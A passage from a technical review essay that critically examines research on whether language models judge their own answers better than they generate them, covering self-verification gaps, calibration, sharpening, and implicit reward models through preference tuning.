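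Their TriviaQA results weaken the case for the objective. Flan-UL2 went from 52.7% with a random sample to 56.9% with the answer it picked itself. The Llama 2 70B base model, which had learned only to predict the next token, went from 53.2% to 56.4%. The two models started at nearly the same level and gained 4.2 and 3.2 points, so there is little difference for the objective to explain. The TruthfulQA results fit the researchers' account better, because Llama 2 70B gained only 0.5 points, while Flan-UL2 gained 4.8.

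A shortage of suitable tasks therefore seems at least as plausible a cause of weak judging as next-token pretraining, the explanation the researchers prefer. If the shortage is the cause, developers can correct the problem in post-training, whereas almost every current language model would inherit a problem caused by next-token pretraining.

### Verdicts on a single answer

In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) gave two models a passage and a question, then had each model judge its own answer. Since the passage was the only source of information, missing world knowledge could not explain a wrong verdict. On three of four reading benchmarks (SQuAD 2.0, DROP and HotpotQA), the models answered more accurately than they judged their own answers. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

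This comparison sets a high bar for judging. By approving all its own answers, a model would already match its generating accuracy p. For any other judge, with the true and false positive rates defined earlier,

verdict accuracy − p = (1 − p)(1 − FPR) − p(1 − TPR)

The first term is the share of all answers that the model correctly rejects, and the second is the share that it wrongly rejects. Verdict accuracy is therefore lower than generating accuracy whenever the model rejects more right answers than wrong ones.

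That can easily happen to a useful judge when most answers are right. The strict verifier from the earlier example accepts 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 90% of the time, only 54% of the verifier's verdicts are correct, yet 98% of the answers it accepts are right. This may also explain the exception for MuSiQue. If the models made more mistakes on its multi-step questions, they had more wrong answers to reject, which would favour self-evaluation even if they judged no better than on the other benchmarks.

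The same arithmetic changes how to read a result in *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The study used OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training data is public, to test models with multiple-choice questions about text known to be in that data. On questions from academic papers, the 32B model answered 83.0% correctly, and 83.8% of its verdicts on its own answers were correct. Approving every answer would have scored 83.0%, although Ye and colleagues describe self-evaluation on such familiar material as reliable. On questions about events after the model's training, 53% to 55% of its verdicts were correct, while rejecting every answer would have scored 56%.

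The 7B model had a different problem. It answered 75.5% of the academic questions correctly, but only 28.0% of its verdicts were right, so it must have rejected at least 63% of its own correct answers. As the strict verifier shows, accuracy alone cannot prove that any of these verdicts were uninformative. But the results give little reason to think that a model trained to answer questions also learns when to trust its answers.

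Bandyopadhyay traces the deficit to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. When evaluating, the models attended to the passage three to five times less than when generating, and they paid hardly any attention to the answer they were judging. This plausibly explains how the verdicts go wrong, since judging requires both the evidence and the answer, but it does not explain why the models attend this way. Training that seldom rewards accurate verdicts could produce this pattern, so the finding is compatible with the view that judging is under-taught.

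Bandyopadhyay nevertheless concludes from a fine-tuning test that the asymmetry is not an artifact of training. The test used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Fine-tuning the models to generate made them accept too many answers, and fine-tuning them to evaluate made them worse at generating.

The first result supports the opposite conclusion. If more practice at producing answers makes a model approve too readily, training does affect judging, and in the direction the view predicts. The second result shows that training on one task can interfere with the other. This interference might reflect a deep conflict between the two abilities, or it might be an ordinary side effect of narrow fine-tuning that mixing both tasks could avoid.

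Neither result shows where the original asymmetry came from, because both models had been through pretraining and post-training before the test began. A stronger test would be to give a model as much practice at judging as at generating, then measure whether the gap remained. If it did, a lack of practice at judging would be an unlikely cause. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* comes closer to this test by training solving and checking separately.

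## The view that judging is the easier task

A model could judge better than it generates even if training neglects judging, because checking an answer often takes less work than finding one. Supporters of this view conclude that a model can improve without outside help. The model writes many answers to a problem and keeps those that pass its own check. Developers can then train it on those answers to improve its first attempts.

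### Sudoku and trivia

Sudoku is a standard example. In the 4-by-4 version, every row, every column and every 2-by-2 block must contain each of the numbers 1 to 4. Checking a completed grid means looking at 12 groups of four numbers and confirming that the starting numbers are unchanged. Solving takes a search, because a number that seems to fit may turn out to be impossible several steps later.

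The gap between checking and solving grows with the size of the grid. Checking takes work roughly proportional to the number of cells, but solving generalized Sudoku is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every puzzle in time that grows only polynomially with the puzzle's size. But this result concerns the best possible algorithm on grids of unlimited size, so it doesn't determine what is hard for a language model on a 4-by-4 grid, which a simple program solves instantly.

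*Mind the Gap* gave models 288 such puzzles, then had each model check its own solutions with the rules spelled out in the prompt. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and keeping only the solutions it approved raised its accuracy to 25.8%. Llama 3.1 70B gained 5.5 points, but most models gained almost nothing. Llama 3 70B solved 1.6%, and filtering cut its accuracy by about half, so it must have been more likely to reject its correct solutions than its wrong ones.

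The researchers suggest that most models' pretraining data included examples of people checking mathematics, but not Sudoku. If so, a model may need practice at checking even when a task is theoretically easier to check than to solve, which fits the view that training improves generating more than judging.

The argument from Sudoku doesn't apply to factual recall. Someone who doesn't know when an obscure treaty was signed can't work out whether a proposed date is right. On Natural Questions, a set of 3,610 factual questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering its answers added 0.3 points. None of the four Qwen-2 models gained as much as one point.

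### How much filtering helps

*Mind the Gap* defines the generation-verification gap in terms of a model f that gives response y to prompt x with probability f(y | x). The true score u(x, y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and J(f) is the model's average true score. A verifier g gives each response its own score, and a function w turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". Reweighting produces a new distribution:

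f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(score that g gives to y)

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. With keep-or-discard weights, the gap is verifier gain calculated question by question and then averaged. For a single question, it works out as

gap = Cov(w, u) / E[w]

where Cov is the covariance and E[w] is the average weight, both taken over the model's own answers. As with verifier gain, filtering helps whenever right answers get higher weights on average than wrong ones.

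The researchers drew 128 answers per question from base models in seven families and compared several ways of judging them. In the quickest, which they call multiple choice, the model gives no reasons, and an answer's score is the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect". In two others, the model writes a short justification, then gives a verdict in one and a score from 1 to 10 in the other. The last is a tournament, in which the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance.

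The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gains are in percentage points. The relative gain is the gain on each question divided by the room for improvement (1 minus the model's accuracy on that question), averaged over all questions.

| Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Gain, one-word judgment | Gain, written 1–10 score | Relative gain, written score (%) |
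|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

One-word judgments produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Written scores gave steadier results, though they never added more than 2.5 points. The researchers report that the relative gain from written scores rises monotonically with the computation used in pretraining, perhaps in proportion to its logarithm. In these figures, the relative gain dips at 7 billion parameters but clearly rises overall, whereas the absolute gain shows no such trend.

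The relative measure can favour large models. Raising accuracy on a question from 98% to 100% counts as much as raising it from 2% to 100%, and large models have more questions that they almost always get right. Dividing each model's gain by its overall error rate removes this effect, and the result still rises with model size, from about 1% for the model with 1.8 billion parameters to about 10% for the largest. So bigger models do seem to remove a larger share of their errors before post-training, but the trend disappeared in the post-trained versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5.

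The researchers also conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, but their figures better support a weaker claim, that small models gain very little from written judgments. Llama-2 7B, their example, improved in seven of eight settings and stayed the same in the other. Its gains from written judgments were all below 0.3 points.

When different models wrote and judged the answers, the gain grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the writer. The researchers say it shrank because stronger models' errors are harder to detect. A model that improves at both tasks may therefore be no better at judging its own work than before.

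### Recognising a fact before recalling it

*The Future of Facts* separates three kinds of gap. In a computational gap, finding a solution takes more work than checking it, as in Sudoku. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising good writing and producing it. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. The researchers consistently found factual gaps, despite the near-zero gains on Natural Questions.

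In their experiment with invented facts, models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. At one stage, verification could be well above chance while generation was near zero. More training usually closed this gap, though it never closed in the smallest Phi-4 model.

The gap reopened when the researchers continued training the models on unrelated facts. They soon lost much of their ability to state the original facts, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models.

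Leading models showed a similar pattern on real facts. The researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor verify the most obscure facts, but could do both for the best-covered ones. They were better at verifying than recalling facts that fell between these extremes. This gap was wider in the smaller versions of both model families, and more reasoning did not close it.

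Checking a fact may require the same knowledge as recalling it, but less of it. A vague sense that two names belong together could be enough to approve a true statement. This would also explain why the models in the updating experiment accepted both the old answer and the new one, since training had paired both with the same question. A test on the Billboard Hot 100 music chart is consistent with this. When asked whether a song held a certain rank in a given week, models were worse at rejecting a song that held that rank in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

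Familiarity could also reconcile these results with those on Natural Questions. It helps a model reject a wrong answer from another source, because the names don't seem to belong together, but it helps much less with the model's own wrong answers, which the model produced because it already rated them as likely. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so this explanation is only plausible.

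### Historical prose and ordinary conversation

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for an aesthetic gap. It presents a benchmark of 866 questions drawn from English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Some questions test factual knowledge, but the hardest require a model to write as a particular kind of author would have. One requires it to write what a theosophical magazine of 1903 might have said about the soul after death. The best model scored 71.7 out of 100 on these writing tasks, on a scale where authentic passages average 90.

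The researchers then took the answers that scored below half marks and showed each one to the model that wrote it, next to an authentic historical answer. The reasoning models rejected their own answer 71% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Underwood and colleagues contrast this with what *The Generative AI Paradox* found, that models acquire generation more readily than understanding. They suggest that reasoning models may have changed this balance, but add that historical imitation may simply be much easier to criticise than to produce.

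The design makes the task easier than ordinary self-evaluation, because another model had already identified these answers as weak and the authentic answer was there for comparison. A model could often have chosen correctly by picking the passage that sounded less like a language model, without understanding the period. Preferring the authentic passage also does not show that the model would have rejected its own answer if shown that answer alone.

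Sieker and Zarrieß tested judging and producing on the same items in pragmatics, the study of how context affects what is appropriate to say. One of their three tasks uses questions with false assumptions, such as "How old is the current king of France?" As a speaker, a model should challenge the assumption. As a listener, it decides whether a response accepts the assumption, rejects it or is unclear.

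On one set of such questions, about German politics, Mistral-7B scored 2% as a speaker and just over 30% as a listener. The researchers count this as an advantage for judging, but random guessing among the three labels would score 33%. The result shows that the model rarely challenged false assumptions, but it doesn't show that the model could recognise when a response challenged them.

Another task tests word choice, such as saying "the sun" rather than "a sun" because there is only one. Models acted as speakers by filling a gap in a German sentence with one of two words, and as listeners by judging whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Qwen-3-14B was 56 points more accurate as a listener. But as a speaker it chose the right word less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, so something other than the language itself, such as the task format, may have lowered its score.

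GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse pattern. Both chose the right word every time, but they were 14 and 18 points less accurate as listeners. They could not have scored higher at judging than at producing, because their production scores were perfect, but they still misjudged sentences whose missing word they could supply. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so even if reasoning training favoured judging on historical prose, it doesn't do so on every task.

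The link between the two abilities on individual items also varied. On the German political scenarios, GPT-4o challenged the false assumption in 97% of the cases it judged correctly and 3% of those it judged incorrectly. On word choice, most models did no better as speakers on the items they had judged correctly than on the others, and many did worse.

### Concentrating probability on likely answers

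In theory, a model can also gain from its own judgment without putting it into words. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* why training a model on its own output should help, since it can't add information that the model lacks. Their answer is that the model already contains "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract by ordinary sampling.

Suppose a model starts its response with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Three continuations are equally likely after A, so each of those complete responses has a probability of 20%. Only one continuation is possible after B, so that complete response has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, starts with A and so misses the most likely complete response, which starts with B.

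Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, because it is the product of the token probabilities, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case. Huang and colleagues treat this as a case of checking being easier than solving, using the model's own probability as the check. They use the term "sharpening" for shifting a model towards the responses it rates highest.

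One way to sharpen a model is to draw N responses to each prompt, keep the likeliest and fine-tune the model on it. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the reward is the logarithm of the response's original probability and a penalty of strength β limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + 1/β)

If three responses start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the most likely one rises to 66% with β = 1 and to 92% with β = 1/4. Sampling can only find a response that the model sometimes produces, so if the most likely one has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the first method needs on the order of 1,000 samples.

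In experiments with seven models, picking the most likely of 50 responses beat a single random sample on every task and often beat greedy decoding. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini, a small open model, on the selected responses raised its accuracy by 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, relative to greedy decoding. Drawing more samples sometimes made the results worse, because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a useful guide or because the most likely responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

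These experiments show that a model's probabilities contain information about which responses are right, but not that the model can use this information when asked for a verdict. Huang and colleagues note that a prompted verdict could serve as the reward in their framework, but they did not test this.

### Errors the model is confident about

Sharpening favours the leading answer whether or not it is right, and filtering has a related weakness. If a model gets a question wrong in every sample, u is always 0, so the covariance in the formula for the gap is also 0. The question then contributes 0 to the average gain, even if the model approves all 128 wrong answers. A model can therefore have a positive gap while completely failing to detect its most consistent errors.

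For example, suppose that on half the questions a model is right in 50% of its samples, and that it accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises its accuracy on those questions from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that on the other half of the questions it is always wrong and accepts 95% of its answers. Average accuracy across all the questions then rises from 25% to 30%, even though the model accepts 83% of its wrong answers.

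Repeated self-training provides evidence that this happens in practice. *Mind the Gap* trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models themselves had approved, then repeated the process. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. The 7B model was right more often on a single attempt, but it got a smaller share of questions right at least once in many attempts. The researchers think the model rejected rare right answers and settled on wrong ones.

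They tested this by changing the judge. The decline disappeared when they filtered the answers with the correct labels instead of the model's verdicts, but it remained when the larger 72B model judged the answers, because that model also approved some of the wrong ones. Leniency was common throughout the study. When models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, the most frequent score was 10.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied the problem in reinforcement learning without correct labels. Some methods reward a model for being confident, and others for giving the answer that most of its samples agree on. They show that all these methods sharpen the model's initial preferences. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then collapsed, and the timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. Training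 on small datasets avoided the collapse.

He and colleagues also tried rewards based on self-verification, which rely on the answer being easier to check than to produce. Performance kept improving without the same collapse, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. Such a check can reject the answer the model first preferred. For example, a Sudoku grid with a repeated number in a row is wrong, however confident the model was when it wrote it.

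## The view that judgment is already present and needs drawing out

The third view holds that models gain the ability to judge in pretraining. If so, a suitable prompt or a little training should be enough to bring it out. Base models offer the cleanest test because they have had no post-training.

### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early version of this test at Anthropic. Base models with up to 52 billion parameters answered questions in trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and sentence completion. The researchers then showed each model the question again, with its own answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigned to "(A) True".

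The researchers wanted P(True) to be calibrated, which means that of all the answers given a probability of 70%, about 70% should be right. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = average over bins of |mean confidence − share correct|

To choose among its answers, a model needs discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a P(True) of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

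Without examples in the prompt, calibration was poor, and P(True) usually stayed close to 50%. With 20 worked examples, the largest model was reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination. This fits the third view, because the model could already separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, and the examples helped it assign sensible probabilities. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than average, and this advantage grew with model size.

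The ability had limits. Showing a model five of its own samples helped it judge short answers, but helped less with code and written-out mathematics. Replacing the last option of a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy, because even the largest model avoided that option. It was better at comparing answers than at recognising that all of them were wrong.

### Calibration before and after post-training

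One reason to expect calibration from pretraining is that the loss −log P is lowest on average when P equals the actual frequency of the next token, so overconfidence raises the loss. Reinforcement learning has no such penalty by default and shifts probability towards whatever gets the most reward.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the base model's probabilities for the four answer options closely matched its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The match was much worse after post-training, but the two versions did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions from a set of professional and academic exams. Post-training seems to have distorted the model's confidence without removing its knowledge.

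The GPT-4 Technical Report contains evidence that post-training can improve judging. On TruthfulQA, base GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at picking the true statement, but it improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained questions from the test.

Some of the lost calibration is easy to recover. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities. When the choice is between true and false, a probability of 99% becomes 86%, but the ranking of answers by P(True) stays the same, so miscalibration that temperature can fix is not a loss of the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

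Later work finds the same pattern in newer models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) calls poor calibration after preference tuning a universal issue and proposes further fine-tuning to repair it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised ECE by 13.1%. Putting the question in the tuned models' usual chat format added another 2.7% to ECE.

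*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures calibration on the meaning of an answer, so that "Washington" and "George Washington" count as the same answer. Nearly all the base models it covers, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but they became underconfident when they reasoned first on mathematics problems. So reasoning before answering can worsen calibration even without post-training, and the good results for base models may not extend to the long reasoning that current models rely on.

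### Predicting a judge's scores

The most direct recent case for the third view is Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*. They asked whether a base model can predict the scores another model will give its answers to open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. The judge was GPT-5.4. It rated each answer from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the model had to predict all five numbers. The researchers measure success by

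agreement = (1 − MAE/9)²

where MAE is the mean absolute error over the five scores. They call this calibration, but it measures agreement with a judge and not the match between confidence and accuracy.

Before any training, the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base, given a few examples in its prompt, reached an agreement of 0.63 on HelpSteer2, a set of rated conversations, and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three other benchmarks. The researchers describe this as well above random guessing. A tougher comparison is a model that gives the same score every time. If the judge used all ten scores equally often, always answering 5 would give an average error of 2.5 points and an agreement of at least 0.52, about what the base model reached on two of the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues don't report the agreement a constant answer would reach on their data.

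Their own examples add to the doubt. The base model wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle, one with its magazine behind the trigger. It also suggested clearing browser cookies to fix Anki, a desktop flashcard program. Both times it predicted scores of 8 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The judge gave both answers 2 for helpfulness. For correctness, it gave the AK-47 answer 1 and the Anki answer 2. Two chosen examples can't settle the matter, but identical predictions look more like a habit than a judgment. The Anki prediction still has an agreement of 0.47, although it was six points too high on both helpfulness and correctness.

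The training method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), alternates two phases. In the first, reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer followed by its five predictions. The reward is

reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × agreement

where quality is the judge's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. If the predictions are missing or unreadable, the reward is −1.

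The squared term penalizes each additional point of error less as the error grows, although it is meant to penalize large errors more heavily. The first point of average error lowers the reward by 0.21, and the fifth lowers it by 0.11. Squaring does make safe predictions in the middle less attractive. If the judge is equally likely to give 1 or 9, predicting 5 earns a reward of 0.31, while predicting either 1 or 9 earns 0.51 on average.

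In the second phase, masked distillation, the researchers take answers the model wrote in the first phase, replace its predicted scores with the judge's actual scores, and fine-tune the model to produce those scores. The loss covers only the score tokens, so the model gets no direct training on the answers. The researchers also select answers so that rare low and high scores appear often enough to learn from.

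After 15 rounds, the researchers tested the model on new prompts. Two judges not used in training then scored the same outputs. The table gives agreement for Qwen3-4B before and after SEE.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 (training judge) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.63 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.65 → 0.71 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
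| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.61 |
| WildBench 2 | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.62 |

The gains carry over to both new judges, so the model did not just learn the quirks of GPT-5.4. It also stayed accurate for answers the judge rated very low or very high, which it could not have done by always predicting the same score. A version trained with only the reinforcement learning phase did worse on every benchmark (0.68 on HelpSteer2), even though it used about 5,000 prompts and SEE used 160.

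Zhang and colleagues argue that 160 prompts are so few that training could only have surfaced an ability the model already had. But training used each prompt 15 times, with eight answers each time, and the resulting 19,200 scored answers are more than enough for a model to learn how a judge uses a scale. Distillation alone, without the reinforcement learning updates, reached 0.61 on Arena-Hard and 0.60 on WildBench, so nearly all the gain on those benchmarks came from showing the model the judge's scores.

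The replication on Llama-3-8B-Base also raises a problem for their account. Llama started lower than Qwen on HelpSteer2, at 0.50, and finished higher, at 0.75. Training could have taught Llama to judge, or Llama could already have had the ability but been harder to prompt into using it. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

A model that can predict its scores may still not know whether its answers are right. Two of the five scores, complexity and verbosity, only describe the answer. The correctness score is GPT-5.4's judgment, and GPT-5.4 gave full marks to the scrambled television solution in Sun and colleagues' test. A model that predicted GPT-5.4's scores perfectly would have predicted full marks too. Agreement among three language models doesn't remove this problem, because they may miss the same errors. Kadavath and colleagues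 compared P(True) with known answers and test programs, so their results, though much older, are better evidence that a model knows when it is right.

### Ordinary models as preference classifiers

If judgment is already present, an ordinary model should be able to serve as a reward model. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, tested this by showing a model one response at a time, asking whether it was suitable, and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token. They preferred whichever response had the higher probability of "Yes". For example, one model's probability of "Yes" was 67% for a correct Fibonacci program and 35% for a program with one wrong starting value.

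RewardBench is a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Eight instruction-tuned models with at most 8 billion parameters picked the better response 60% to 78% of the time when their choices were read from their probabilities, compared with 50% for guessing. The same models did far worse when they had to write out a score, often because they gave both responses the same score. The probabilities contained distinctions that were lost in the written scores, as expected under the third view.

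However, instruction-tuned models consistently beat their base versions, so post-training helped, though perhaps only by improving their understanding of the question. All four models specialised in mathematics did worse than general instruction-tuned models. Garg and colleagues suggest that training on long chains of reasoning left these models less able to follow an instruction to answer only yes or no. If so, their worse results may reflect difficulty with the answer format rather than poorer judgment.

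The mathematics results are also odd. Llama-3.2-1B picked the better response in 88% of the mathematics pairs, compared with 55% for the larger Llama-3-8B and 46% for Qwen-2.5-3B. The smallest model is unlikely to be the best of the three at mathematics, so differences in style between the good and bad responses may have decided many of these comparisons.

### A reward read from next-token probabilities

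Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make the strongest theoretical claim for this view, that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model. Their argument treats writing as a series of decisions. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and an unknown reward says how good each choice is. The writer is an expert who aims for high total reward but keeps some randomness, controlled by a number α. Such an expert picks tokens with probability

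π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

where Q(s, a) is the value of choosing a, counting everything that follows. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the expert's choices to the reward. One form of it looks for the Q that makes the observed text most probable.

Next-token training does the same thing. A language model computes a number for each possible token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with this very formula. Training adjusts the logits to make the text as probable as possible, so the trained logits can serve as Q. The reward for a token is then its Q minus the value V of the state it leads to:

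r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(next state) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(next state)

When the rewards for a whole response are added up, each V cancels against the next, and only the first remains:

total reward = α log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so the hidden reward model gives a higher score to whichever response the language model is more likely to write. This is the signal Huang and colleagues used for sharpening, derived in a different way. Here too, a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one if the model is more likely to write the wrong one.

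Whether a model's probabilities count as judgments of quality depends on the assumption that its training data came from an expert. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a requirement that the data be near-optimal expert demonstrations. Carefully chosen fine-tuning data may come close. Pretraining text includes common errors, and under this assumption those errors count as things an expert wanted to write.

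Li and colleagues also prove that the derived preference probabilities differ from the expert's by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the response in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token. Since probabilities can never differ by more than 1, this bound is informative only if it is below 1. With α = 1 and a response of 500 tokens, that requires an error below 0.004 for every token in every context, which no real model is likely to achieve.

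In practice, the method picked the better response 70.2% of the time on RM-Bench, another set of response pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best of three methods that prompt the same model for a verdict reached 64.6%, and the best of four trained reward models reached 70.1%. The method's accuracy varied widely by subject: 91% on safety, 85% on chat, 57% on mathematics and 53% on code. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't show what pretraining alone provides.

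Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. According to the theory, a second round would change nothing, because after the first round the model is already optimal for the reward contained in its own logits.

### A preregistered test that failed

*When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, a 2026 pilot study, tested whether a base model is better at telling valid reasoning from invalid reasoning than at generating valid reasoning. The researchers fixed the design and the rule for success in advance. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed every criterion, and they cancelled a planned run with a 7-billion-parameter model.

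The study is very small, with one model of 1.5 billion parameters and 51 problems from the AIME competition. The researchers chose problems that the model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. If the model had reliably told correct solutions to these problems from incorrect ones, it would have judged better than it generated. But these are also the problems whose solutions such a small model is least likely to follow. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about problems within a model's reach, or about larger models.

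A follow-up on models with up to 72 billion parameters seemed to show the same failure everywhere, but its test could not detect whether the reasoning mattered. The test compared how probable a fixed final answer was after sound reasoning and after corrupted reasoning. A reviewer noticed that the corrupted version still displayed the original final answer, so a model could repeat that answer without regard to the reasoning.

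Corrected tests partly reversed the conclusion. At every model size where the researchers could confirm the result, the models responded to the content of the reasoning. On every problem, the model's token probabilities showed a sign of the corruption where it occurred. Instruction tuning made yes-or-no verdicts five times as discriminating, though the increase may still be small because the starting level was very low. The failure on the original test still stands, but a base model whose token probabilities reflect an error, but which cannot give a useful verdict on it, is close to what the third view describes.

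### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

The fivefold increase could mean that instruction tuning drew out a hidden ability or that it taught a new one. There is a similar dispute about problem solving. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) report that it started with the observation that some models trained with RLVR solve more problems than their base models on a single attempt, but no more when each gets many attempts. One explanation is that the base model already contained every line of reasoning and training made the good ones more frequent. Wen and colleagues argue instead that RLVR promotes correct reasoning.

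Checking whether a model gets a verdict right at least once in several attempts doesn't measure its judgment, because ten coin flips will include the right yes-or-no verdict 99.9% of the time. A fairer test would compare how well the trained model tells correct answers from incorrect ones with the best that anyone can get from the base model without changing its parameters, whether through better prompts, token probabilities, or a simple classifier fitted to its internal activity. If the trained model does better, training has probably added something, although a cleverer prompt for the base model might later close the gap. Otherwise, training has probably only drawn out an ability that was already there.

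For a method like SEE, a useful control would be a second model trained on the same answers with the judge's scores shuffled among them. That model would learn the format and the usual range of scores, but not which answers deserve which scores. Only the improvement beyond this control would involve judgment.

Transfer is another test of this view, because an ability that is already general should need little practice on each new task. Kadavath and colleagues trained their 52-billion-parameter model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. They measured discrimination as the probability that the model gives a higher predicted chance of success to a question it usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

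| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, sentence completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Sentence completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Code | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Practice at predicting whether it could answer trivia questions improved the model's predictions on every other task, which is hard to explain unless it already had some relevant knowledge. But its predictions for sentence completion and code improved greatly once it practised on those tasks too, and this broader practice helped even with school mathematics, which was in neither training set. Some of what transferred may have been a sense of which questions are hard for any model. Two models with different pretraining data each predicted, on average, a 46% to 48% chance of success on trivia questions that only it could answer,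 and 41% on those that only the other could.

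## Whether preference tuning teaches a model to rank answers

Preference tuning seems the most likely of the standard post-training stages to teach judging, because its data consist of judgments about which of two answers is better. But a model could learn to write better answers from these data without learning to judge answers.

### Likelihoods, implicit rewards and stated verdicts

A learned preference could show in three places. The first is the likelihoods, if the model gives the better answer a higher probability than the worse one. The second is the implicit reward, which measures how much tuning has changed an answer's log-likelihood from that of a reference model, usually the same model before preference tuning. The third is the verdict the model states when asked. Lambert reproduces a standard prompt for this, which gives the model a question and two answers and tells it to ignore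 their order and length. The model then writes a short explanation, followed by a code for the first answer, the second or a tie.

A system that has a model check its own work normally relies on the model's stated verdict. The implicit reward is harder to use because calculating it requires running both the tuned model and the reference model.

### How DPO trains the implicit reward

DPO starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to find a model π that earns a high reward r without moving too far from the reference model π_ref:

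maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the penalty for moving. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best possible model is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

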